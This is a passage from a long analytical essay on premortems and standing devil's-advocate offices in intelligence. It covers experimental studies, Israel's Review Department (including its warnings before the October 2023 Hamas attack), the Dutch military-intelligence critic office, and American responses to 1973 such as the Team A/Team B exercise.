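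That comparison favours the premortem, because it came first and the later reviews could add only the risks it had missed. The two methods found about the same mix of serious and minor risks. The contractors had good reason to call the premortem efficient, but a risk register lists what people worried about, and many of those risks may never have happened.

Thinking of plausible reasons is easier than knowing which ones matter, and this is true of AI models too. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts of an event would disagree. For one set of events, the researchers used eleven prompts, one of them a premortem. They then generated many forecasts of each event and looked for the facts on which the forecasts actually differed. The two lists overlapped less than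 they would have if the researchers had shuffled the items between them at random. No people took part and most of the prompts were not premortems, so the result does not count against Klein's method, but it is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to do a premortem for a team.

### Confidence falls, then recovers

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested whether the exercise makes people less sure of a plan. They had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. Some did a premortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

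A premortem treats the plan's failure as certain. This seems to matter, because people who list only a plan's drawbacks also think about how it could fail. Veinott's team credits both the certainty and the focus on reasons for failure.

The students then wrote down solutions to the problems, and their confidence rose again, most of all among those who had done the premortem. This may have been reasonable, since a plan deserves more confidence once someone has fixed its flaws. But people can also feel that a problem is solved just because they have written a solution beside it. An Israeli planner in 1973 who listed "surprise attack" might have added that military intelligence would give several days' warning, and been reassured by a promise that was about to fail. A leader who wants to know how sure the advisers are should therefore ask both before and after they work on solutions.

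In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether imagining any definite future would have the same effect. They gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a possible security breach, which required everyone at the university to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed from the students with the unrelated task. Their confidence fell more, by about four-fifths of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for an experiment of this kind.

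In a second experiment with 43 students, people who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as people who did it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference, but a solo premortem may still help a leader who has no time to assemble a team.

These experiments do not show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. People are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the predicted events happen. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman gives the example of generals who, if well calibrated, win about 70 percent of the battles they give themselves a 70 percent chance of winning.

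Suppose a leader gives every plan an 80 percent chance of success and lowers this to 60 percent after a premortem. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often such plans succeed. The table gives the leader's average Brier score, where lower is better.

| How often the plans succeed | Leader says 80 percent | Leader says 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Five times in ten | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Eight times in ten | 0.16 | 0.20 |

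In the first row the leader was overconfident and the premortem helps, but in the second it does harm.

Ideally, a premortem would lower confidence in bad plans much more than in good ones. To test whether it does, researchers would need many plans with known results. Veinott's students and Keysor's each judged a single plan, so their answers can't settle the question. A premortem could instead lower confidence uniformly, as calibration training did when researchers taught intelligence analysts to judge their own certainty. The analysts gave better answers on one task, but on another they were already underconfident and became more so.

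### Blaming the weather

Lower confidence may also come with a distorted view of why a plan would fail. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set a health goal, or tried to solve anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined an unspecified result, or skipped the exercise.

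The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction, those who had done a premortem were no more likely to take it.

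Bad luck can fairly explain a wrong basketball prediction, since a fan has no influence on the game, but it is a poorer excuse for missing a health goal. Gandhi and colleagues published this work in conference proceedings, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Their participants also worked alone on private goals, while in a team a colleague can mention a cause that the plan's owner leaves out.

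Some of Klein's examples fit the pattern, though. At one very large company, executives imagined the failure of a billion-dollar environmental project. One suggested that interest had faded after the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency for revising its policies. Both dangers may have been real, but neither executive had to admit that the company might have misjudged the project.

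A government that overrates its own side needs a premortem to bring out its own mistakes. In a premortem before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, Israeli ministers might have blamed foreign pressure or unreliable allies before questioning their own belief that most Lebanese would welcome an Israeli victory. The person running the session could require everyone to name at least one mistake by the group itself. This is easy to do, but researchers would need to test whether it overcomes the tendency to look for outside causes.

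### Better plans and different decisions

The most direct evidence that premortems improve what people go on to do comes from another experiment at Michigan Technological University. Working in small teams, 52 army cadets planned and carried out six timed field exercises. They checked their plans with a standard military procedure for half of the exercises and with a short premortem for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less prone to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. *Premortem light* (2016), an earlier presentation of the experiment, covered 48 cadets and reported that their plans were also better with the premortem.

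Each team used both methods, so the improvement cannot have come from assigning more able cadets to the premortem. It may have come partly from looking ahead in a structured way, whether or not anyone imagines failure. In *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023), some of the 119 three-person teams held an "event preview" before a timed puzzle task, discussing what they wanted to achieve, what might help or hinder them, and how they would proceed. The previews showed promise for both performance and communication, although the other teams did no preparatory exercise.

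The cadets and the puzzle teams were going to carry out their tasks in any case. Leaders deciding whether to escalate can also choose not to, but even admirers of the premortem doubt that it will often lead them to that choice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman belonged to a school of thought opposed to Klein's, as McKinsey's *Strategic decisions* recounts, but he praised the premortem as a valuable method that takes few resources. Quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), he guessed that a premortem on a plan about to go ahead would generally lead to useful adjustments but would not cause anyone to abandon the plan.

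Koller and Lovallo recommend holding the premortem after the decision to proceed. In their view, it should reduce a project's risks without reopening the choice, and people can raise concerns more safely because they do not seem to be attacking the project. If so, people are more candid partly because the decision is settled, which also limits their concerns to how the project is carried out. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* describes a premortem held just before the final commitment, when leaders can still say no. But people who object at that point are threatening the decision itself and may feel less safe.

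A standard premortem can also encourage too much caution, because it covers only one side of a choice. Ministers considering a war would imagine the war going badly, but not what might happen if they stayed out. Klein now teaches a "double-barreled" variation. *The Power of Pre-mortems*, ShadowBox Training's description of his course, presents it as a way to balance risk against inaction. That balance would matter in a premortem on a plan to race for advanced AI, since supporters of racing often argue that holding back is more dangerous.

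Miller used premortems from 2002 to 2007 while leading an outside red team that reviewed concepts and strategies for the US Defense Department's leadership. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, had introduced him to the method. Miller reports that in a couple of dozen reviews, both the red team and the sponsors of the concepts learned something new from the exercise every time. That is a much weaker effect than getting sponsors to drop a concept.

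Miller and Rosenblum also warn of dangers that governments are more likely to face than companies. News of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress, distort the debate and weaken support for the strategy. Officials who dislike a plan may use the exercise to water it down, or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore held their government premortems within a trusted group and without a written record.

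That secrecy probably makes senior people more candid. But a small trusted group is unlikely to include someone like the Israeli lieutenant whose assessment had no effect in 1973. And if nobody writes anything down, the group cannot check years later which dangers it foresaw or whether its leaders acted on them.

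## Standing devil's-advocate offices in Israel and the Netherlands

Israeli military intelligence has had a standing review office, the Review Department, since the aftermath of the 1973 war, and the Dutch military intelligence service set up its own in 2008. The staff of such an office are employed to object. They put their objections in writing and can raise them again as events unfold, whereas a premortem lasts an hour or two and its participants then return to their usual work.

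A permanent devil's-advocate office should be useful even when leaders see no need for it, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing during a crisis that the prevailing view needs a critic. In September 2023 the head of Israel's office, as his post required, disputed the official view that Hamas wanted quiet. Hamas attacked less than three weeks later, and the army was not ready.

### How the Review Department works

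Israelis usually call the department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". It belongs to the Directorate of Military Intelligence, which prepares the national intelligence assessment for the prime minister and cabinet as well as for the army. The department's officers criticise papers by the directorate's analysts and write rebuttals.

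Kuperwasser, who headed the directorate's research division for five years until June 2006, describes the department in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). His own analysts wrote many of the papers it criticised. He says its staff are very experienced officers known for unconventional thinking, and that the analysts respect them. The department's memos go directly to the office of the director of military intelligence and to all the main decision-makers, so an objection doesn't have to pass through the research chief whose analysts it criticises.

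The department can also write papers on its own initiative, not only in reply to papers it disagrees with. Its officers examine sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. As in a premortem, they can explore a disaster without first proving that it is probable.

The director of military intelligence is a major general, and the head of research is a brigadier general. The military's own book on the department, *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), thanks its former heads and staff, especially two colonels, a lieutenant colonel and a major. Officers at that level have access to generals and can send them papers, but cannot make them respond.

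The best-known account of Israeli devil's advocacy gives the critic far more power than the real department has. In a zombie film that the book retells, a Mossad agent explains that Israel's National Security Council has ten advisers. If nine dismiss a danger, the tenth must argue that it is real, however absurd it looks, and the agent says this keeps Israel always ready for the worst. The real department can describe an unlikely attack, but someone else decides whether to move troops.

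Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department's conclusions, and Kuperwasser reports that senior officers do not hold it against them. These memos might be a stronger safeguard than the devil's advocate office, because they let analysts express authentic dissent, which worked better than assigned dissent in Nemeth's experiments.

But analysts seldom write these memos. Kuperwasser suggests that they may not need to, because the finished official assessment already reflects several opinions. Analysts may also distrust the promise of protection, since a young officer whose superiors decide on promotions has reason to be careful despite the rules. Either would account for the small number of memos. An anonymous survey of how often analysts had privately disagreed with a final paper would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

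After 1973 the military also asked its regional commands to produce analyses that would compete with the directorate's. The Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, acquired analysis units too. Kuperwasser nonetheless thought only military intelligence could supply a complete picture, and he rejected the criticism that military conformity stifles original analysis. He pointed to the directorate's slogan, "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action", and to the two channels for dissent. In 2007 he wrote that Israel's arrangement had shown no disadvantage in practice.

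### Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000

In early 2000, Israeli troops and an allied Lebanese militia, the South Lebanon Army, still held a strip of southern Lebanon, which Israel had invaded in 1982. Ehud Barak, the prime minister and defence minister, wanted to withdraw even without an agreement. His plan depended on Security Council Resolution 425, which in 1978 had called on Israel to withdraw. Complying with it would give Israel international legitimacy, and the army and its allies would hold the strip until the diplomacy was complete.

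Bouchnik-Chen (2020), drawing on Amos Gilboa's history of the withdrawal, describes two opposing papers from military intelligence. The analysis department expected the situation to deteriorate to the point where Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement fighting the Israelis there, might severely threaten the Galilee, in northern Israel next to the border. The Review Department suggested that withdrawal would instead help bring about a kind of armistice along the border.

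Here the official critics were the optimists, although devil's advocates are often imagined as pessimists. They argue against whatever their colleagues believe, so they will be reassuring when the service is alarmed, and the reverse when it is calm. A government considering escalation therefore can't count on the office to consistently urge restraint. If analysts thought a war too risky, a devil's advocate doing the job properly would have to argue that it was safer than it looked.

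Israel did withdraw that May, but the department's paper is unlikely to have been the reason. Gilboa, a former head of the analysis department, based his history on internal documents and interviews with the people involved. According to the Meir Amit Center's *Intelligence and Decision Making*, a summary of his findings, Barak made his main decisions without consulting military intelligence. The service was not part of the group that prepared the cabinet's decision of 5 March, and it wrote its first assessment of leaving without an agreement only after Barak had decided to do so.

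Barak had been chief of staff and felt he already understood the military threat. He wanted to know how long the South Lebanon Army could hold out and how international bodies would treat an Israeli withdrawal under Resolution 425. Military intelligence did not study the militia, because its job was to study the enemy, and its reports on the diplomacy reached Barak after he had the information from his own channels. A small office in the defence ministry, with long-standing contacts in Lebanon and at the UN, handled both questions.

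Ynet's *Secrets behind Israel's historic withdrawal from Lebanon* recounts that the army's commanders strongly opposed leaving unilaterally. The Review Department's dissenting paper could therefore have been useful to Barak as evidence that even military intelligence was divided, although it didn't change his mind. Someone who knew only about the paper and the date of the withdrawal might credit the department with a decision that Barak had reached without it.

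The department's forecast also needs some care. Looking back 15 years later, Gilboa judged that the pessimists had been right about a good deal:

- Hezbollah took complete control of southern Lebanon and built up a force that could deter Israel.
- It treated the Shebaa Farms, a disputed area at the eastern end of the border, as a legitimate place to attack Israelis.
- The withdrawal could serve as an inspiration for Palestinian violence.

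But they had somewhat exaggerated the danger to northern Israel and played down what might restrain Hezbollah, particularly the legitimacy that Israel gained by complying with the UN resolution. Gilboa writes that "the music of Military Intelligence has always been the music of military marches," and complains that his old service described the risks of leaving and neglected the opportunities.

The border was fairly quiet for six years, apart from clashes centred on the Shebaa Farms, until Israel and Hezbollah fought a war in 2006. Someone judging the two papers in 2005 would probably have preferred the Review Department's, but might have chosen the other a year later. Neither "a severe threat" nor "a kind of armistice" comes with a date or a probability, so it is hard to say which was the better forecast. The department clearly supplied a possibility that its colleagues had neglected. The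 Mossad, a separate civilian agency, had not supplied it. Gilboa found that the Mossad's assessment also exaggerated the threat and gave Barak no new insights.

The worst surprise of the withdrawal was the collapse in May of Israel's ally, the South Lebanon Army. Israeli troops left in haste, well before the date Barak had planned. Military intelligence had left the militia out of its assessment. A department that criticises intelligence papers tends to focus on the subjects those papers cover, and may be slow to ask about matters that no analyst is assigned to study.

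### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through Israel's border barrier, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Military intelligence had believed that Israel's power deterred Hamas and that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. According to Roll, Israel's political leaders shared this belief and had done much to create it. They thought Hamas valued its rule over Gaza too highly to risk a war, and they had built their Palestinian policy on that assumption. There were some grounds for it, as there had been for the conception of 1973. Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, the latest in May 2023.

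The head of the Review Department disagreed. He listed his attempts to warn his superiors in a letter written on 3 December 2023, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises Channel 12's report.

| Date in 2023 | What the head of the department did |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Sent a first note to decision-makers in the army and the government |
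| 26 September | Sent a second note to the same readers and made the argument in a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session |
| 27 September | Made it again at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence |

His central claim was that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel". He thought Hamas saw the strategic situation changing fundamentally, particularly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. On this view, Hamas had more to lose by waiting than the official assessment implied.

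He was right about the direction of events and broadly right about their timing. But in the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he gave no date beyond "soon" and did not say where Hamas would strike, with how many men or how. "Confrontation" could equally mean rocket fire, which Israel had been through many times, or thousands of men crossing the border. A general who accepted the notes in full might have put more air-defence crews on alert and left the border posts as they were.

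Both the argument and the belief it challenged were about what Hamas wanted. A reader could agree that Hamas had new reasons to fight and still think it too afraid of Israel's response. Other evidence would have made that view harder to defend. More than a year before the attack, Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for an invasion of this kind, but officials had set it aside as an aspiration beyond the group's abilities. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the southern command had warned that Unit 8200, the main electronic intelligence unit, was collecting too little on Gaza, and nobody had fixed this. Together, the motive, the plan and the gap in coverage make a much stronger warning than the motive alone, but the quoted passages mention neither the plan nor the gap. A review office is well placed to combine such evidence because its staff are not tied to one desk, but it can do so only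 if it has access to all of it.

Much less is known about the response. The Times of Israel describes four warnings but no reply to any of them. In early 2025 the military published some findings from its internal review. According to Roll's summary of the findings on intelligence, information that contradicted the prevailing view was available up to a few hours before the attack, but officers did not use it to challenge their assumptions. Roll adds that more authoritative figures "decisively rejected" the people who dissented, but this describes dissenters in general and does not establish what happened to these particular notes.

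The recipients may not have read the notes, may have found the argument weak, or may have thought it plausible but too vague to act on. Knowing which is true would help a great deal, because each possibility points to a different remedy. The letter doesn't show this, since it records only what the officer sent. He also wrote it two months after the attack, when he had good reason to show that he had done his duty. The two notes don't have that problem, because they are dated before the attack and went to many people. An official inquiry could compare them with the letter and ask each recipient what they did next.

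Some readers may have discounted the notes because of where they came from. The department's normal work includes papers on disasters that its colleagues think unlikely, and most such disasters do not happen. Regular readers of these papers may find it hard to tell when the author is seriously worried. The head of the department seems to have been worried, since he made the same case four times in a week. If so, he was a sincere dissenter whose job title made him look like an assigned one, which would have reduced his influence, going by Nemeth's evidence.

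Neither the official critic nor a second agency corrected the shared assumption. Military intelligence no longer had the monopoly it held in 1973, because Shin Bet shared responsibility for assessing Gaza. In March 2025 Shin Bet published part of its review and admitted that it had largely failed to read the signs of a coming attack. Roll notes that, unlike in 1973, no senior figure in 2023 had been pressing an alternative view for months. A colonel's two notes in the last weeks of September could hardly make up for that.

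### The military's defence of its own critic

*פרקליט השטן* appeared as the department approached its fiftieth year. Major General Aharon Haliva, who led military intelligence at the time of the Hamas attack and resigned in 2024, supported its publication. The book's main message is that a culture of review cannot exist without an institution of review. It argues that people protect their egos, and that analysts have more at stake than most because their intellect is central to their identity. In its view, finding their own blind spots is beyond human ability, so they need a reviewer who is both inside and outside the organisation, like the side mirror of a car.

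If this is right, it is not enough for a service to hire open-minded people and encourage them to speak up, as is commonly suggested. Such people leave or get promoted, and a new commander may not want to hear from them. An office with a name, a budget and a place on the distribution list is harder to lose. According to the book, personal ability and social skills help a reviewer greatly, but the institution should not depend on them.

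The book's evidence from the Catholic Church is weaker than it looks. The Church recognised saints at a far higher rate after it gave up its traditional devil's advocate in 1983, and the book treats this as an example of what happens without a filter. But the Church also simplified the whole procedure for making saints that year, under a pope who wanted more of them, so the loss of the devil's advocate may have had little to do with the increase.

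The events of 2023 also suggest that an institution may be necessary for a culture of review without being enough to create one. It could even do some harm, if other officers come to feel that doubt is now another department's responsibility. The book warns against leaving self-criticism to a handful of officers, and says that those with the authority and responsibility for the assessments should do most of the work. On this view, the department is a formal extension of the decision-maker's own thinking. That is an attractive idea, but it makes the department only as useful as the decision-maker allows.

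The book acknowledges that heads of intelligence research bodies are among the many people who doubt the department's value, but Kuperwasser, who once held such a post, praised it. Part of the resistance may come from the Hebrew word for "review", *bakara*, which according to the book sounds mechanical and suggests pedantry and hindsight. The department's survival for half a century doesn't settle the dispute, because it could have survived either because it was useful or because no director wanted to abolish a reform prompted by the 1973 war.

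The book also raises, but does not answer, the question of how to judge whether the department succeeds. Counting the times it was right or wrong may miss its purpose, because an office that must oppose the prevailing view will usually be wrong if the service is usually right. A better test would be to compare assessments before and after the department criticised them, and see whether the revised versions stated probabilities more accurately or led commanders to take useful precautions. Without some such test, supporters can count accurate warnings as successes and still defend inaccurate ones as healthy scepticism.

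Another question in the book is whether to move the function to the national level and give it a basis in law. A law might protect the post from abolition, though a prime minister could still ignore its advice. A critic who worked for the cabinet could examine Israeli plans as well as assessments of the enemy, and could have asked in 2000 what would happen if the South Lebanon Army collapsed. Earlier attempts to put someone between the agencies and the prime minister give little reason for optimism. Several prime ministers tried having an intelligence adviser, as the Agranat Commission had recommended, but none of the attempts lasted. Kuperwasser reports that the three intelligence services threatened to isolate anyone who took the job. Prime ministers also disliked the idea of a go-between, which is why they did not give the National Security Council, founded in 1999, the power to oversee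 intelligence.

### The Dutch devil's advocate

The Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service created a devil's advocate in 2008 to improve its analysis and counter groupthink, without a famous failure prompting it. Claver, who holds the post, describes the office in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*. He leads a small, autonomous team that reports directly to the service's director.

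The team has full access to information, which matters because a reviewer who sees only a finished paper can test its reasoning but cannot notice a report that its author left out. In its early years the team did dozens of reviews annually. It checked finished intelligence products for faulty assumptions and weak logic, and sometimes ran scenario exercises, introduced competing hypotheses or wrote a contrary analysis.

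Claver says he aims to test whether an assessment is consistent and well supported, rather than to prove it wrong. His team looks for links that analysts have imagined and weak signals they have missed. This task is broader than arguing the opposite case, and it avoids one of the Israeli department's difficulties. Readers learn more from an objection when the reviewer could have found the paper sound than when the office always objects. The drawback is that nobody may have a duty to press an unpopular alternative when the official view merely looks sound.

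The team also tries to make its criticism easier to accept. Its members discuss each report with the analysts and treat it as a chance to learn rather than punish. After an investigation they brief colleagues, hold informal presentations and follow up in person. They also keep written records. Claver warns of "contrarian fatigue", in which colleagues tire of a critic who objects too often. He cites the research on authentic dissent to argue for critics who have studied a question thoroughly rather than people playing a part.

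Over time the office also began to assess how far the service depended on information from foreign allies, whether its analytical methods worked and how well the organisation ran. When budgets tightened in 2012, the office's staff designed a system that linked spending to intelligence needs and collected feedback from the people who received the reports. Some departments then began to see the devil's advocate as part of management instead of a fellow professional, and tensions grew. Analysts may welcome a colleague who finds a flaw in their argument, but they will probably tell less to one who also helps decide whose budget to cut. Claver credits steady support from senior leaders with keeping the office effective.

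More recently the team has begun to examine the data, models and algorithms that produce parts of the analysis. A critic can question a written argument line by line, but a system that sorts vast amounts of data may give a result without any readable argument for it. Claver lists bias, false correlations and misplaced confidence in the machine's output among the dangers. Reviewers of these systems need technical skills that an experienced intelligence officer may lack.

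Claver gives the number of reviews the Dutch office carried out in its early years only as "dozens". He does not say how many led analysts to alter a conclusion, change a stated probability or withdraw a paper, which a government thinking of copying the office would want to know. Claver and van de Meeberg (2021), in *Devil’s Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, ask in their subtitle whether the office is an effective instrument for quality assurance. They describe it as a source of valuable feedback to management on how the service performs and what its customers think of its work, but such feedback could be useful without changing the main judgements.

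Both writers also had close ties to the service. In *Ongekend en onderscheidend*, a history of Dutch military intelligence, de Graaff (2022) thanks Claver as the service's devil's advocate and van de Meeberg as its "living memory" and his regular contact there. Insiders can see reviews that nobody else may read, but their ties make it harder for them to conclude that the office has little effect.

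The office's effect is also hard to separate from a wider improvement in Dutch military intelligence. De Graaff, who had three years of unrestricted access to the archives, finds that poor resources, political indifference and unhealthy competition with other services long held military intelligence back, and that it has become more professional and effective since about the end of 1999. The devil's advocate was introduced partway through this improvement. If Dutch assessments are better now than they were in 2007, the office may have contributed, but so may better staff and a larger role for the service.

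The Dutch probably have the material for the first good test of whether a permanent critic makes a service's judgements more accurate. Dozens of reviews a year would add up to more than a hundred cases within a few years, and the office keeps written records. Researchers with security clearance could record what the reviewers objected to in each assessment, what the analysts changed and what eventually happened. Ideally, they would also compare these assessments with similar ones that nobody reviewed.

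Claver hopes the office also strengthens decision-makers' confidence in intelligence. This helps if review has removed the errors. But a minister who hears that a paper has passed the devil's advocate may trust it more even when the review changed nothing, and that extra confidence could be dangerous before a decision to escalate.

### Israel's reforms since October 2023

The Hamas attack put more pressure on Israel to reform its intelligence than any event since 1973, but in June 2025 Roll found only "very timid initial steps" towards dealing with the structural roots of the failure. The war was still going on, and the government was reluctant to appoint a national commission of inquiry. Three inquiries since the Agranat Commission had recommended changes to how Israel assesses intelligence, but military intelligence had kept its dominant position throughout.

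The directorate's reform, as Israel National News describes it, would mostly help soldiers who are already fighting. The military doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and placed intelligence centres with the advancing forces, so that units receive processed information quickly. Officials in the directorate acknowledged that the real test would be the next strategic surprise, and said that better technology would not be enough. They wanted to end the overconfidence that had led senior officers to ignore accurate warnings from their juniors, including the soldiers who watched the Gaza border.

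On 4 October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, presented broader conclusions to the army's senior commanders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*, the army will now base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on assessments of what they intend. It will prepare to face a surprise attack on several fronts at once, even if both deterrence and early warning fail. Several branches of the military will review the threat scenarios every six months, and commanders will face more surprise drills. The army has already more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve roles. Zamir's plan also calls for a culture in which officers question assumptions.

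Public accounts do not make clear whether the Review Department itself has changed. The announced measures concern force levels, border defence, drills, intelligence collection and the directorate's working methods. None of those reported gives the department more staff, a more senior head or a right to a written reply. Encouraging every officer to question assumptions is consistent with the advice in the military's own book, but the book's central argument is that such encouragement fails without an institution to support it.

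The new rule on readiness could matter more than any change to the department, because it makes the critic's task easier. In September 2023 the head of the Review Department had to persuade people that Hamas had changed its mind. Under the new rule, he would have needed to show only that Hamas could attack, and the army would have had to guard against it whatever Sinwar was thinking. The idea is not entirely new, since a parliamentary inquiry in 2003 and 2004 wanted military intelligence to concentrate on military matters, including warnings of war based on an adversary's capabilities.

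Such a rule is expensive, particularly for a small country that relies on reservists. Every soldier on alert at a quiet border is missing from a job or from another front, and enemies can always do more than they are likely to do. Commanders under pressure to save money may start to leave out capabilities they think an enemy will never use, and so go back to relying on estimates of intentions without saying so. A future chief of staff could also drop the rule after a few calm years.

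Assessing capabilities also takes judgement. Israeli officials set aside the Hamas invasion plan partly because they thought the group could not carry it out. Even if the army had followed the new rule in 2023, it might have left the border thinly defended because it underestimated Hamas. The six-monthly reviews could catch such mistakes if reviewers are free to say that an enemy has become stronger or that a barrier is weaker than it looks.

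The rule is also better at preventing surprise than at preventing an unwise attack. Zamir's plan puts more emphasis on offensive operations to stop serious threats from developing. Roll describes a similar approach in Syria, where Israel has intervened more than ever before because it is unsure what the new leaders in Damascus intend in the long run. Assuming the worst about an enemy is sensible when planning a defence, but it also gives planners a constant reason to strike first. The Review Department mainly criticises assessments of the other side, so it is poorly placed to test whether such a strike would succeed.

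## Competing teams and red cells in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies were as wrong as Israel's in October 1973. Two days before the attack, they called a major war unlikely in their joint watch report. On 6 October the CIA judged in a bulletin that a military adventure would be suicidal for Syria's president. A month before the war, William Colby had become director of central intelligence, the official who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. He soon told Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

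Israel set up a permanent office in response to the same surprise, while Colby's staff studied the idea for more than a year without setting anything up. American governments later tried competing teams, a small unit for unconventional thinking, and a legal duty to consider alternatives.

### Why Colby's proposal failed

In late 1973, Colby's staff noted that "everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and that the quarrel would be over the details. One of Colby's deputies, General Daniel Graham, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts and then looked for a way to make the role permanent. He suggested that the officer in charge of a national intelligence estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on a question, could appoint someone to search earlier papers for weaknesses. Where the agencies had agreed year after year, the advocate's case could go in an annex and be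 clearly labelled as artificial.

Colby's staff then interviewed current and former managers, and in November 1974 reported that most were against a formal system. They had several objections:

- Advocates would take more and more extreme positions, because they and everyone else knew they were playing a role.
- Policymakers would not know what to do with the result. One official asked whether the agencies should cite a view they had no grounds to accept and "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it".
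- Analysts and their supervisors should question a draft while they are writing it, when it is easiest to change.
- A permanent critic would imply that the majority was always wrong. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of the estimates, thought this showed a "disquieting lack of confidence" in the analysts.

Nemeth's experiments later gave some support to the worry about role-playing. The argument for relying on ordinary editing is weaker, since analysts already had that duty in October 1973. The managers were also judging a check on their own work. Colby's staff noticed that managers generally preferred the options least likely to have any real effect.

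Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, proposed a critic with a more modest purpose, which was to remind analysts of what they had overlooked rather than give policymakers a second conclusion. He wanted an outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the daily intelligence. His proposal would have addressed the complaint about confused readers, but hardly Carver's complaint about trust.

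In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, offered Colby a compromise. A paper would get a devil's advocate only if it was unusually important or clearly controversial, or if it contained a judgement that would do great harm if wrong. The advocate, a senior officer, would follow the paper from start to finish and gather the views of other dissenters. If a mistake might be very damaging, the director or the board of agency heads would also receive a written report.

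Concentrating criticism where errors would do the most harm is a good idea, because it lets a manager say that the majority is probably right and still appoint a critic. The test of harm would have covered the estimates of October 1973, while a test of controversy alone might not have, because the agencies agreed. But Wilson left the appointment of advocates to whoever held Carver's post, and Carver was the plan's sharpest critic.

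No record has been found that Colby acted on the proposal. In 1977 the CIA gave part of the task to a review panel of three senior experts. In 1982, nine years after the war, a superior asked the panel about devil's advocacy. The panel reported that its record was mixed and recommended an experiment on one or two subjects.

### Team A and Team B

In competing-team analysis, two teams interpret the same evidence separately. This avoids the main weakness of an assigned advocate, because each team can argue for what it believes. The best-known attempt, in 1976, came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rather than from Colby's project. The board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the national estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. Colby deflected its request for the exercise in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it.

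The board had reason to be suspicious. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the estimates of the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built. In 1964, analysts expected it to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a smaller force than America's.

The main public account of the exercise is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Three outside groups, called B Teams, studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team A" was the analysts already writing that year's national estimate, a much broader document. The two sides worked separately, with occasional contact, and met formally three times after the B Teams had finished their first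 drafts.

Accounts differ on who chose the outsiders. The Senate committee found that members of the advisory board took an active role in the choice. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian of Russia who led the team on Soviet objectives, denied this for his own group. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) says that he picked every member himself with Bush's approval and had never met anyone on the board before he took the job. Either way, the members came from one end of the debate, and the committee concluded that this had predetermined the outcome.

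Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice, arguing that it made sense to pick people who disagreed with the earlier estimates because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. A similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier exaggeration of Soviet strength.

Moynihan's argument is good for a red team, whose job is to attack a judgement, but weaker for an exercise meant to discover which conclusion the evidence supports. If a director recruits people who already think the Soviet threat is worse than the estimates suggest, and they still think so after reading the files, he learns little. He would learn much more if a panel with mixed views reached the same conclusion.

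The teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked without publicity. Both sides could calculate the quantities under discussion from shared data, and the Senate committee praised their give-and-take. Pipes's team addressed the much broader question of what Soviet leaders wanted, which satellite photographs could not settle. It also put much of its effort into attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write an alternative to parts of the new one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

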